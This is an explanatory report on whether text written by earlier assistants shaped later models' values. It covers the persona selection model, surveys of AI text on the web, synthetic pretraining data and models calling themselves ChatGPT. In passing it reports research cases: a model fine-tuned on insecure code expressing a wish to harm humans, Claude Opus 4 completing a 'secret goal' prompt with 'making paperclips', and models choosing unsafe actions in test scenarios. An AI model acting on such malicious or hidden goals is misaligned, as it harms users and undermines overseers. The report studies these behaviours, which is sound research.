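# Assistant-Generated Text in Pretraining Data as a Source of Shared Values Among Language Models

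## The claim that early assistants shaped later models' values

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these models into chat assistants. OpenAI released the best known, ChatGPT, in November 2022. People have since posted a great deal of text written by ChatGPT and its successors on the web, where developers gather text to train new models. Assistants from different companies also give similar answers to moral and political questions. One proposed explanation is that later models picked up some of their values from text that earlier assistants wrote. "Values" here means elicited values, the preferences that researchers infer from a model's answers to surveys, choices and dilemmas. The word implies nothing about what a model feels or believes.

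### How developers make an assistant

Developers build an assistant in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they run the network over hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages, books and computer code, and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that it predicts each next token a little better. Nobody picks the individual sentences in this text. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026), a study of where models' statements about themselves come from, notes that a base model may continue a question with more questions, because questions often follow one another in its training text.

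Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which continues the next-token training on a small set of dialogues where an assistant answers a user's request well. In preference optimization, raters compare two answers to the same request, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Some developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check, such as whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct.

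The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, published its training data stage by stage. Šekrst counted about 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues and four trillion tokens of pretraining data, a ratio of roughly one to six thousand. If training on the dialogues mostly draws out what the model learned in pretraining, then the contents of the web matter a good deal for how an assistant behaves.

The claim that early assistants shaped later models' values has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, text written by early assistants caused most of the similarity in values between different developers' models. In the weak form, the text only added to a similarity that would have existed anyway. An experiment that shifts a model's values by adding assistant text to its pretraining data supports the weak form. Supporting the strong form also requires an estimate of how much similarity other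 causes produce.

### Four routes from one model to another

Contamination is the unplanned route. Users post their chats, writers publish articles that ChatGPT drafted, and a web crawl collects both alongside human prose.

Developers also add model-written text to pretraining on purpose, and this text can come from other companies' models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to generate almost 15 million documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a model from Alibaba's Qwen family write short first-person moral reflections, which they inserted into about a tenth of their pretraining documents.

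In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This commonly happens in post-training, where a stronger model's answers serve as example dialogues. A model can also influence another as a rater, by choosing which of two answers is better. Its choices steer the training, even though it supplies no text for the other model to copy.

A model called talkie went through both of these post-training routes. Its developers trained a base model of 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, as they explain in *Introducing talkie*. That corpus contains no assistant text apart from any accidental leaks, which the developers worked to prevent. They first taught the model to follow instructions with examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page. They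 then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge in preference optimization, and finished with supervised fine-tuning on conversations between Claude Opus 4.6 and talkie, as they describe in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog.

If the chat version of talkie agreed with Claude on some moral question, its pretraining text would be a very unlikely cause. But comparing only the two finished assistants would show the same agreement that contamination might produce. The claim is about influence through contamination and synthetic pretraining data. Distillation and model-written ratings are confounders, meaning separate causes that can produce the same result, so a test of the claim has to hold them fixed or rule them out.

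### How pretraining text could carry values

The proposed mechanism starts with prediction. To continue a forum argument well, a model needs some representation of who is arguing, what they want and how they write. Minder and colleagues use "persona" for the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A base model trained on text from millions of speakers can simulate many of them.

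In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then draws out and refines one of them, "the Assistant". Each training example acts as evidence about which character is speaking. This accounts for a strange result from other researchers, in which a model trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm humans. A person who slips security holes into someone's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training shifted the Assistant towards malicious characters in general.

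In its strictest form the idea is a piece of probability theory. Write h for a possible persona and D for the post-training dialogues. Then

P(h | D) ∝ P(D | h) × P(h)

where P(h), the prior, reflects how prominent the persona was in pretraining, and P(D | h) measures how well it fits the dialogues. Take a corpus that makes a ChatGPT-like chatbot twice as likely as a helpful human expert to be the voice behind a polite, informative answer. If the post-training dialogues fit both equally well, the odds stay at two to one. When a user later asks about capital punishment, which no dialogue covered, the answer will lean towards whatever the chatbot would have written. This is how an early assistant's opinions could reach a new model whose developer never trained for them. If the dialogues contain many answers that only one of the two would give, however, they can overwhelm the prior.

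Before 2022, a base model had to piece together the character of an AI assistant from science fiction, customer-service scripts and examples of helpful people, whereas a corpus full of ChatGPT transcripts contains complete examples of that character. Marks and colleagues write that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the personas of current assistants, and that each generation may leave behind a concept of an AI assistant on which the next one builds. They give no measurement for either statement. Their nearest example is an experiment in which they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal. The model filled in "making paperclips", the stock goal of runaway machines in discussions of AI risk. They find it very implausible that post-training taught this. The example shows that AI characters in pretraining text can influence the Assistant, though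 this character came from people writing about AI and not from any assistant's output.

Other work supports the general mechanism but does not settle ChatGPT's role. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that when models were fine-tuned on stories about human characters, the characters' traits could transfer to the Assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal representations of personality traits form during pretraining and persist through later alignment training. The persona selection model had assumed this, but nobody had directly demonstrated it.

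Marks and colleagues claim no originality for their model and say they are unsure how complete it is. They regard the strict probabilistic version as somewhat too strong, and one of their experiments shows why. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it avoids, then let Sonnet 4.5 continue the message. It produced the outcome that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and the other outcome 1 per cent of the time. Across many variants, its base model gave the two outcomes about even odds. Post-training had therefore changed how Sonnet 4.5 predicted other speakers as well as how it played the Assistant. Marks and colleagues add that researchers do not understand well how much post-training teaches from scratch, and that it may teach more as developers spend more on it. An assistant needs to inherit less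 from its corpus if post-training teaches it more.

Šekrst's counts raise a more specific difficulty. She compared Pythia, whose corpus predates the spread of chat transcripts, with OLMo 2, whose corpus includes some. The phrase "as an AI language model" does not occur in Pythia's corpus. In the corpus she used as a stand-in for OLMo 2's, it occurs around 730 times in 2.6 trillion tokens, or 0.28 times per billion. In OLMo 2's example dialogues, the rate is somewhere between 2,400 and 2,900 per billion. She had expected the newer base model to learn from web text to deny being conscious, but it did not, even after four trillion tokens. It referred to chatbots in 29 per cent of its continuations but seldom spoke as one, and 74 per cent of the cases where it did came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. After post-training, the ratio of first-person to third-person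 AI talk rose thirtyfold. This suggests that the base model had mostly learned to write about AI assistants, and that post-training taught it to speak as one. However, her models are very small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and she measured how they describe themselves, which may develop differently from their moral views.

### Rival explanations

Models from different companies may agree because they trained on the same human writing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of post-trained models that corresponds to behaving like the Assistant, then steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along it. The base models began to describe themselves as helpful people. The association with being an AI seems to arrive mostly in post-training. This fits the view that the Assistant is built from human writing, even in models from 2024, when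 ChatGPT's writing was already online.

Models may also converge with no text in common. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares five models from separate groups, each trained on a different language. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, their internal representations scored between 0.61 and 0.84 for matched text, against an average of 0.18 for the unmatched comparison. The result shows that some agreement can arise without copying, although similar representations of meaning are very different from similar opinions about abortion or taxation.

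Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, studied the narrow range of answers that assistants give to open-ended requests. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on about a thousand examples, 30 of them showing the format of a metaphor, and found that it strongly favoured certain images, such as time as a river, that appeared nowhere in those examples. When they added a single example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt the comparison. The sameness was already latent in the base model and fine-tuning brought it out, which counts against the view that post-training creates it. The finding does not show whether the sameness came from human or assistant text, because the web text used to train a 2024 model includes both.

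Similar post-training is the other main rival explanation. Companies want assistants that are helpful, polite and cautious about harm, and if they give raters similar instructions, the raters will reward similar answers. Developers also share data. Tice and colleagues and Minder and colleagues both drew on the public safety datasets WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix for post-training. Shared aims and copying can be hard to tell apart even in a controlled study. Minder and colleagues wrote a constitution, a document setting out the values they wanted, and had the Qwen model apply it in both pretraining and post-training. Their small models' value rankings correlated strongly with those of leading commercial assistants. The constitution may have set out values those companies also want, or the reflections Qwen wrote may have passed on some of its own leanings.

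### Observations that would separate the explanations

One test is to compare models trained on text from before ChatGPT with models trained on later text. If early assistants supplied the shared values, the earlier-text models should agree with one another less than the later-text models do, provided that their post-training is the same. If the values came from shared human writing, there should be no such break in late 2022. It is hard to vary the date of the text and nothing else. The base model talkie has a counterpart trained on modern text with the same architecture and amount of computation, but their training texts differ by some ninety years of human opinion as well as by the presence of chatbots. Two corpora that end shortly before and shortly after ChatGPT's release would make a better pair.

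The amount of assistant text is easier to control, because a developer can vary it in otherwise identical corpora and see whether the model's values change in proportion. Tice and colleagues did something similar with text about AI. Their baseline model chose the unsafe action in 45 per cent of scenarios. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31 per cent, and adding about one per cent of documents on well-behaved AI systems reduced it to 9 per cent. A small amount of text can evidently matter. However, their documents describe AI conduct in scenarios matched to many of the test questions, whereas a stray ChatGPT answer about gardening carries much weaker information about values.

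A third kind of evidence is resemblance to one particular earlier assistant. Training on human text should move models towards common human opinion, and similar developer aims should make a model resemble any assistant built with those aims. Only training on ChatGPT's text predicts that a later model will resemble ChatGPT more than other equally polite assistants from the same period, especially in quirks that no developer would choose. The clearest example is identity mismatch, where a model claims to be another company's product. Distillation during post-training produces the same resemblance, so the test works only on base models or on assistants whose post-training data are public.

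Values learned in pretraining must persist through post-training to affect users. Tice and colleagues gave all their models identical post-training and then tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with the added good examples still chose the unsafe action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the baseline. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI systems was less safe than the baseline before post-training but safer afterwards on the same questions. Minder and colleagues found that the benefits of their pretraining reflections shrank when the post-training dialogues did not match the persona in those reflections. An inherited value may therefore last in one developer's assistant and disappear in another's, even if both base models were trained on the same ChatGPT transcripts.

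## How much AI-written text reaches training data

Early assistants can have influenced later models through pretraining only if enough of their text got into the pretraining data. Developers take much of their web text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that scans the public web about once a month and publishes each scan for free use. Researchers can run AI detectors on samples of this archive to estimate how much of the text a language model wrote or revised. The detectors do not identify the model, so this method cannot show how much of the text came from ChatGPT.

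### One web page in four

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. It included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, because detectors are unreliable on very short passages. About 58 per cent of the archive's page captures meet that condition. The paper estimates that by August 2026, 23.6 per cent of such pages contained text that a model had written or edited (95 per cent interval 22.9 to 24.4).

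The share grew by 0.2 percentage points a year up to February 2023, by 4.6 points from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 points after that. Working backwards from these rates gives a share of about 11 per cent in January 2025. If a model's training crawls ended then, the share of AI-generated text in them was far below the 2026 figure.

AI-generated text is more common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score that rises when well-linked domains link to a site. AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages in the top tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, and on 27.5 per cent of pages in the lowest tier, which is largely small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The gap barely changed when they gave every tier the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain endings. The two lowest tiers hold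 70.5 per cent of the pages and account for 78.8 per cent of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

The share of AI text also varies with language and type of site, so the amount in a corpus depends on which parts of the web a developer keeps. The share was 32.8 per cent among English-only pages and 17.0 per cent among pages with no English. It was 29.5 per cent on .com domains and about 6 per cent on .edu and .gov domains.

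### Correcting for detector error

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts that it leaves alone. The flagged share of a sample mixes correct flags on AI pages with false flags on human pages:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the standard correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

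true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In a hypothetical example, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 25 per cent of a sample. The true share of AI-written pages is then (0.25 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.85, or about 23.5 per cent. In a sample of 10,000 pages, 2,353 would be AI-written, and the detector would flag 2,118 of them. It would also wrongly flag 382 of the 7,647 human-written pages, for a total of 2,500 flagged pages.

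The estimate depends heavily on the error rates. If the sensitivity were 0.60, the same 25 per cent would imply a true share of 36 per cent. If instead the specificity were 0.90, it would imply about 19 per cent.

Visokay and colleagues estimated the detectors' error rates and the true share of AI-written text together in a Bayesian model, which starts from stated assumptions and updates them with data. Their main detector, Open Pangram, was trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. For English pages they also used Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. They treated flags on crawls from before 2022 as false positives, because language models had written very little of the web by then. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages in those crawls and 28.5 per cent of bilingual ones.

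They tested that assumption on 20,100 of the early pages with Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same company as Open Pangram. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of these pages. Pangram 4 flagged none of those and only two others, which supports treating Open Pangram's flags on the early pages as mistakes.

Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because nobody has a labelled sample of AI pages from the web. Visokay and colleagues estimated it from benchmark collections of known AI text. After they excluded texts that overlapped with Open Pangram's training data, the detector identified about 72 per cent of fully AI-generated English text. It identified only 36 per cent of AI text in other languages, and the AI text in that benchmark came from 2023-era models. The non-English estimate is therefore less certain. It ranged from 13.3 to 18.4 per cent as they varied their assumptions, while the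 English-only estimate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points.

In recent crawls, the second detector, Binoculars, flagged only 8 to 13 per cent of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, although it caught 34 to 73 per cent of the AI-involved text in the benchmarks. Binoculars may find current AI text on the web much harder to recognise than benchmark text, or many of Open Pangram's flags may be false. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 only on early web pages, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

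The headline figure also depends on how the detector's accuracy is assumed to change over time. After 2021, a rise in flagged pages can mean that AI text spread or that the detector became worse at recognising human text. The main model allows the detector's accuracy to change once, after the early crawls. Across 15 versions that made this assumption and let prevalence vary over time, the estimate for August 2026 stayed between 22.3 and 24.2 per cent. A smaller pilot let the detector's specificity drift continuously and fitted the data about as well, but its final figure fell anywhere between 9 and 22 per cent, with a decline late in the series. The narrow interval around 23.6 per cent therefore understates the uncertainty, and the late acceleration in growth is less certain than the rise itself.

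### Why other surveys report 10, 35 and 50 per cent

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. They found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of pages from July 2026. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35 per cent.

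The two percentages differ because most of the web is old. A crawl collects whatever is online, including pages that people wrote in 2012. If AI text appears only on pages published since ChatGPT, then

AI share of all pages = share published since ChatGPT × AI share of those pages

Dividing Pew's figure of 10 per cent by its figure of 35 per cent implies that about 29 per cent of the pages were new. This estimate is rough because, according to the methodology page of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a readable date, and those pages are not a random sample.

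Dolezal and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that by mid-2025 about 35 per cent of English-language pages newly added to the Internet Archive were AI-generated or AI-assisted. This agrees with Pew's figure for dated pages, though Pew's comes from a year later and a different archive.

Graphite, a marketing agency, counted only articles. In October 2025, its *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* reported that AI-generated articles had overtaken human ones in November 2024. That study used one detector, which wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT. In May 2026, Graphite replaced it with *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which covered 55,400 articles and averaged the results of three detectors, each with a false positive rate below 2 per cent. The new estimates were 3.3 percentage points lower on average.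 The share of newly published articles that were mainly AI-generated reached 36 per cent within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48 per cent within two, then stayed near 50 per cent from early 2025 to early 2026.

Correcting for detector error moves the 50 per cent figure by less than a point, given a specificity of about 98 per cent and a sensitivity of about 99 per cent. However, Graphite measured sensitivity on articles that three current models wrote from short summaries, and it did not test drafts that a person had edited afterwards. It also kept only pages with a publication date and the hidden label that publishers use to mark a page as an article, which would usually exclude a shop's product page or a plumber's home page.

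| Survey | Pages counted | What counts as AI text | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, at least 500 characters of main text | Any AI writing or editing, corrected for detector error | 23.6% (August 2026) |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages from the same sample | The same | 32.8% (August 2026) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English-language pages | Significant signs of AI authorship, uncorrected | 10% (July 2026) |
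| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release | The same | 35% (July 2026) |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language pages | AI-generated or AI-assisted, uncorrected | About 35% (mid-2025) |
| Graphite | New English-language articles | Mainly AI-generated, average of three detectors | 50% (early 2026) |

The gap between 10 and 32.8 per cent for English pages is the hardest to explain, since both studies sampled Common Crawl and used Open Pangram. Pew did not correct its 10 per cent figure for detection errors, but doing so would close little of the gap. Open Pangram flagged about 1 per cent of pages in Pew's crawls from before ChatGPT. Correcting for that rate and a sensitivity of 72 per cent would raise Pew's figure to only about 13 per cent.

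The choice of pages matters more. Pew kept pages with almost no prose and ran the detector on all the text of a page, including menus and footers. Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram would flag 13 to 19 per cent of English pages without their length requirement and text extraction. They say this range brackets Pew's result, but Pew's 10 per cent lies below it. Some of the remaining difference may come from the cut-off scores. Pew chose its cut-off to match a commercial detector, while Visokay and colleagues chose theirs to flag 1 per cent of a benchmark of human text.

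Graphite's plateau is also hard to reconcile with the accelerating growth that Visokay and colleagues report. A steady 50 per cent among new articles would keep raising the AI share of all pages, because new pages keep displacing old ones, but the rise should slow as the total approaches 50 per cent. For growth to speed up, the AI share of other kinds of page must have been catching up with that of articles, or site owners must have been revising old pages with AI. The detector may also have begun to flag more human writing as AI-generated.

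Pew's counts of words and punctuation marks give some evidence that does not depend on a detector. On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues counted 27 words that language models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "tapestry". Their frequency rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 21 in the second half of that year, and has stayed between 23 and 28 since. The rate of em dashes hardly changed until 2025, then rose to about twice its early-2023 level. The word counts fit an early jump in AI-written text followed by a plateau, while the em dashes fit a later rise. However, newer models may write differently from older ones, and people may have picked up some of the same words.

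### From the crawl to the corpus

These surveys measure the raw crawl, which developers process heavily before training. Developers usually combine many crawls. At the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report, a corpus with the same number of pages from every month between January 2019 and August 2026 would have AI text in about 6 per cent of its pages, a quarter of the figure for the latest crawl. A corpus that reached back to 2013 would have a smaller share.

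The next step is deduplication, because a page that stays online appears in crawl after crawl and many sites copy one another. Software finds exact copies by comparing short numerical fingerprints of documents. To find near copies, it breaks each document into overlapping runs of a few words and discards a document that shares most of its runs with another. Deduplicating across several crawls removes many repeats of old human-written pages, which raises the share of AI text. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), however, Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each crawl separately because that produced better models than deduplicating all of them together. This leaves repeats of old pages in the corpus, which lowers the share of newer text.

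Near-copy detection would reduce a human article reprinted on a thousand sites to one copy, but it probably lets most assistant answers through. If a thousand people ask ChatGPT whether it is wrong to lie to a dying relative, it will word its answer differently each time. The answers would count as separate documents even if they all took the same moral position.

Quality filters then remove pages that look like spam or broken text. Some use simple rules to drop pages that are too short or repetitive, and others use a language model. Wenzek and colleagues scored pages in *CCNet* (2020) by how well a small model trained on Wikipedia could predict them, so that developers could keep the more predictable ones. For an educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used an assistant, Llama 3 70B Instruct, to grade sample pages, then trained a classifier to imitate its grades.

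These filters probably favour AI text. Model-written prose is fluent and predictable, which is how Binoculars detects it, so a filter that rewards predictability should tend to keep it. An assistant used as a grader may also give higher scores to writing that resembles its own. Removing short pages would raise the AI share further. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 23.6 per cent of all pages contain AI text, but 30.2 per cent of pages with 300 words or more do, about twice the rate on shorter pages.

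A filter that preferred university, government or widely linked sites would lower the share of AI-written text, since such text is rarer there. The net effect of filtering depends on which filters are used. Running the same detector on a crawl before and after filtering would measure it, but neither Pew nor Visokay and colleagues did this.

Developers could also screen for AI text directly. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for a whole corpus of unknown origin. The score measures how much the corpus differs from a reference sample of text from before AI writing was common, combining vocabulary variety, the frequency of rare phrases, and how closely three small language models agree on how predictable each document is.

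In small experiments, the score ranked corpora by how much AI text they contained, even when the test text came from model families left out of the calibration. Myakala and colleagues also tested it on legal, clinical and programming text, which is repetitive and easy to mistake for AI writing. A simple threshold flagged clean corpora four times as often as intended, and a better calibration brought the rate close to the target. The researchers warn against removing more text than the amount of AI text present. AI text did not lower accuracy in their fine-tuning test, so a developer who cares only about accuracy may have little reason to filter it out, whatever its effect on a model's values. However, some researchers expect accuracy to fall when models train on model output over many generations.

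### Text that developers add on purpose

Several developers have disclosed large amounts of synthetic pretraining data, and their figures are far more precise than any estimate of contamination. According to Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), synthetic text supplied 40 per cent of the tokens in the training mixture, model-written rewrites of web pages 15 per cent, and ordinary filtered web pages another 15 per cent. The synthetic part contained about 290 billion distinct tokens, which the model saw nearly 14 times. The report describes OpenAI's GPT-4 as the teacher of the Phi family, which gives an early OpenAI model a direct route into another model's pretraining without going through the public web.

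The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a corpus of 36 trillion tokens. Earlier Qwen models generated trillions of them, as textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code. Any values this text carries therefore pass from Alibaba's older models to its newer ones. The synthetic text also complicates comparisons between Qwen models trained before and after ChatGPT's release.

NVIDIA built its *Nemotron-CC* dataset (2024) from 4.4 trillion tokens of deduplicated English web text and 1.9 trillion tokens that a model generated from that text, so 30 per cent of the dataset is synthetic. The model, Mistral NeMo 12B, rewrote weaker pages in a cleaner style and turned better ones into questions and answers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a similar method, in which a model rephrased knowledge-rich documents in varied styles so that training could reuse them without repeating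 them word for word. OLMo 2's pretraining included synthetic mathematics problems in a short final phase.

Much of this material is unlikely to carry many opinions. A worked algebra problem is unlikely to include views on capital punishment, and a rephrased encyclopedia article mostly keeps the content of the original. But post-trained assistants wrote all of it, and question-and-answer formats present the writer as a helpful answerer. In the persona account, this is evidence about who is speaking, even when the subject is algebra. The reports give token counts and methods but seldom describe the moral or political content of what the models wrote.

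### Pages, tokens and the assistant's voice

Longer pages supply more training tokens, so the share of pages with AI text can differ from the share of words on those pages. Visokay and colleagues found AI text in 15.2 per cent of pages under 150 words, 16.7 per cent of pages with 150 to 299 words, and 30.2 per cent of pages with 300 words or more. As a rough estimate, if pages in the three groups averaged 100, 225 and 900 words (invented figures), and AI pages were as long as human pages in the same group, pages with AI text would hold about 28 per cent of all words, compared with 23.6 per cent of pages.

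The share of words written by a model would be lower, because a page can mix human and AI text. In one benchmark that Visokay and colleagues used, recruited writers worked with current language models on essays and scientific texts, and the models produced a median of 77 per cent of the tokens. Applying that proportion to every page with AI text would reduce the 28 per cent figure to about 22. It would fall further if the longest pages on the web, such as court rulings and old novels, are mostly human. The detectors do not show how much of a text a model wrote. Open Pangram flagged 94 per cent of the co-written benchmark texts, and the Pangram models flagged at least a quarter of those in which a language model had written less than a quarter of the tokens.

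Most AI-generated text is probably not an assistant talking to a user. A roofer who asks ChatGPT to polish his services page, for example, publishes text about roofs in the voice of a roofing company. That page may teach a model to favor certain words, but it contains little about fairness, obedience or politics. A transcript in which ChatGPT declines to help with a revenge plan, explains why and suggests talking to a friend is much stronger evidence of an assistant's character. The surveys would count each as one page with AI text. None of them reports the token share, the share that survives filtering, or the share made up of assistant transcripts, which matters most to the contamination claim.

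Common Crawl also misses many of the places where people post their chats, because its crawler cannot reach pages behind logins and many large social media platforms block it. Visokay and colleagues note that a page of short comments gets a single score, so one pasted ChatGPT answer in a long thread may barely change the score. Surveys of Common Crawl also don't cover the posts that developers license from social platforms.

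Šekrst's count of the phrase "as an AI language model" is one of the few hints of how many chatbot transcripts a processed corpus contains. The phrase occurs roughly 730 times. If each occurrence marked a transcript of 500 tokens, a length chosen only for illustration, transcripts would make up one token in seven million. The true share could be far higher, since most assistant answers never use the phrase and people often delete it before posting. But some of the occurrences may come from journalists quoting chatbots.

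Researchers have also published large sets of chat logs. *WildChat* (2024) contains a million conversations between ChatGPT and its users, and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains another million with 25 models. Developers can easily add these sets to pretraining data, though they are more obviously useful for post-training. If conversations averaged 1,000 tokens, the two sets would total 2 billion tokens, or 0.02 per cent of a ten-trillion-token corpus. The documents that Tice and colleagues added to pretraining made up a share about fifty times as large, and all of them dealt with AI conduct.

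## Models that call themselves ChatGPT or Claude

When a chatbot calls itself by a rival chatbot's name, that is more specific evidence about its training data than a count of AI-written pages. The name probably comes from text in that data by or about the rival.

### Cases from 2023 and 2024

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) collects several early cases. Users of Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese speech-technology company iFlytek, found that it appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer. When one user asked for details of its API, it gave an OpenAI link. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another label and said that companies training on the same public datasets, some of which contain OpenAI links, will get similar outputs.

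When a user asked Google's Bard in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it, Bard answered yes and denied that Google had. It maintained this when the user switched to English. The question named Baidu, so Bard may partly have been agreeing with a suggestion. Google's Gemini Pro also claimed, in Chinese, to be Baidu's chatbot Wenxin.

In December 2023, a user of xAI's chatbot Grok posted a refusal in which Grok cited OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the web was full of ChatGPT output and that xAI had accidentally picked some up when it trained Grok on web data. He said xAI had used no OpenAI code. Developers seldom blame contamination so plainly, but this explanation also suited xAI because it ruled out deliberate copying.

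The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. When the AI researcher Lucas Beyer sampled its answer eight times, it claimed to be ChatGPT in five and DeepSeek-V3 in three, according to Neowin's *DeepSeek-V3 has a problem*. Beyer remarked that this gave a rough idea of the training data. With only eight answers, the true rate of claiming to be ChatGPT could lie between about 25 and 90 per cent. A 2026 sweep that sent 56 queries to each model found another model's name in 16 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's responses.

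The wording of the question probably explains some of that gap. When Willison asked "what model are you?", DeepSeek-V3 answered that it was based on GPT-4, but when he asked which DeepSeek model it was, it answered correctly. EMEA Tribune's *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, adds that the model answered questions about DeepSeek's API with instructions for OpenAI's. Mike Cook, a researcher TechCrunch consulted, thought the model had seen raw ChatGPT responses but could not tell where. They could have come from web pages or from a dataset that DeepSeek collected on purpose.

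### Why the commonest name wins

A model has no built-in record of its own name, so it predicts a name the same way it predicts any other word. Developers usually collect the pretraining text before the new model is public, so that text contains many examples of older assistants introducing themselves but almost none of the new assistant doing so. Li and colleagues similarly argue that a model relies on patterns from pretraining unless fine-tuning teaches it who it is.

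As an approximation,

P(name | an AI assistant is introducing itself) ≈ introductions with that name / all such introductions

The invented counts below show how this works for a new assistant whose developer has not yet taught it a name.

| Name given in the introduction | English text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 600 | 200 |
| Claude | 200 | 50 |
| DeepSeek | 150 | 450 |
| Qwen | 50 | 300 |

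When the question is in English, the model's answer is "ChatGPT" 60 per cent of the time. When it is in Chinese, the answer is "DeepSeek" 45 per cent of the time and "ChatGPT" only 20 per cent. The weights are the same in both cases, but the language of the question is part of the context, and different names are common in each language.

Sampling can exaggerate the lead of the most common name. Services often generate text at a temperature below 1, which raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.7, ChatGPT's probability rises from 60 per cent to 73 per cent, and Qwen's falls from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, the model gives the most common name almost every time.

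Post-training can teach a model its own name, but may not do so equally well in every language. For example, if the developer writes most of the naming examples in English, the assistant might name itself correctly in 99.9 per cent of English answers but only 90 per cent of Chinese ones. If the remaining answers are distributed as in the table, it would call itself ChatGPT in 0.06 per cent of English answers and DeepSeek in 4.5 per cent of Chinese ones.

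A model can misidentify itself without any contact between companies. Li and colleagues also list reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 when users asked through the API. When OpenAI trained GPT-4, there was far more text about the older models than about GPT-4, so the base-rate account predicts this error.

### A sweep of 190 models

A larger 2026 sweep tested 190 models with eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages. Each model answered each question five times per language at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 320 answers.

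The main technical obstacle was hidden system prompts, which hosting companies add without showing them to the user. These prompts may tell a model its name or give it a false one. The researcher started with 238 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, and checked how many input tokens each host counted for a trivial message such as "hi". The count should be no more than about ten, including formatting, so a higher count meant that the host had added text. This left 180 models with at least one host that passed the check. The researcher ran ten more models directly.

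About 60 per cent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, yet the median model did so in less than 1 per cent of its answers. Each model gave 320 answers, so even a rare error had many chances to appear. A model that errs in 0.3 per cent of answers has a 62 per cent chance of at least one error in 320. Scoring mistakes have the same effect. GPT-4o mini extracted the names from the answers, and if it misread one answer in 300, about 65 per cent of consistent models would still show a mismatch. The 60 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of how serious the problem is in a typical model.

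Across all languages, the models gave a wrong name in about 4,900 of 60,800 answers, or about 8 per cent. The half of the models with the lowest rates must have given fewer than 300 of these, so at least 94 per cent came from the other half.

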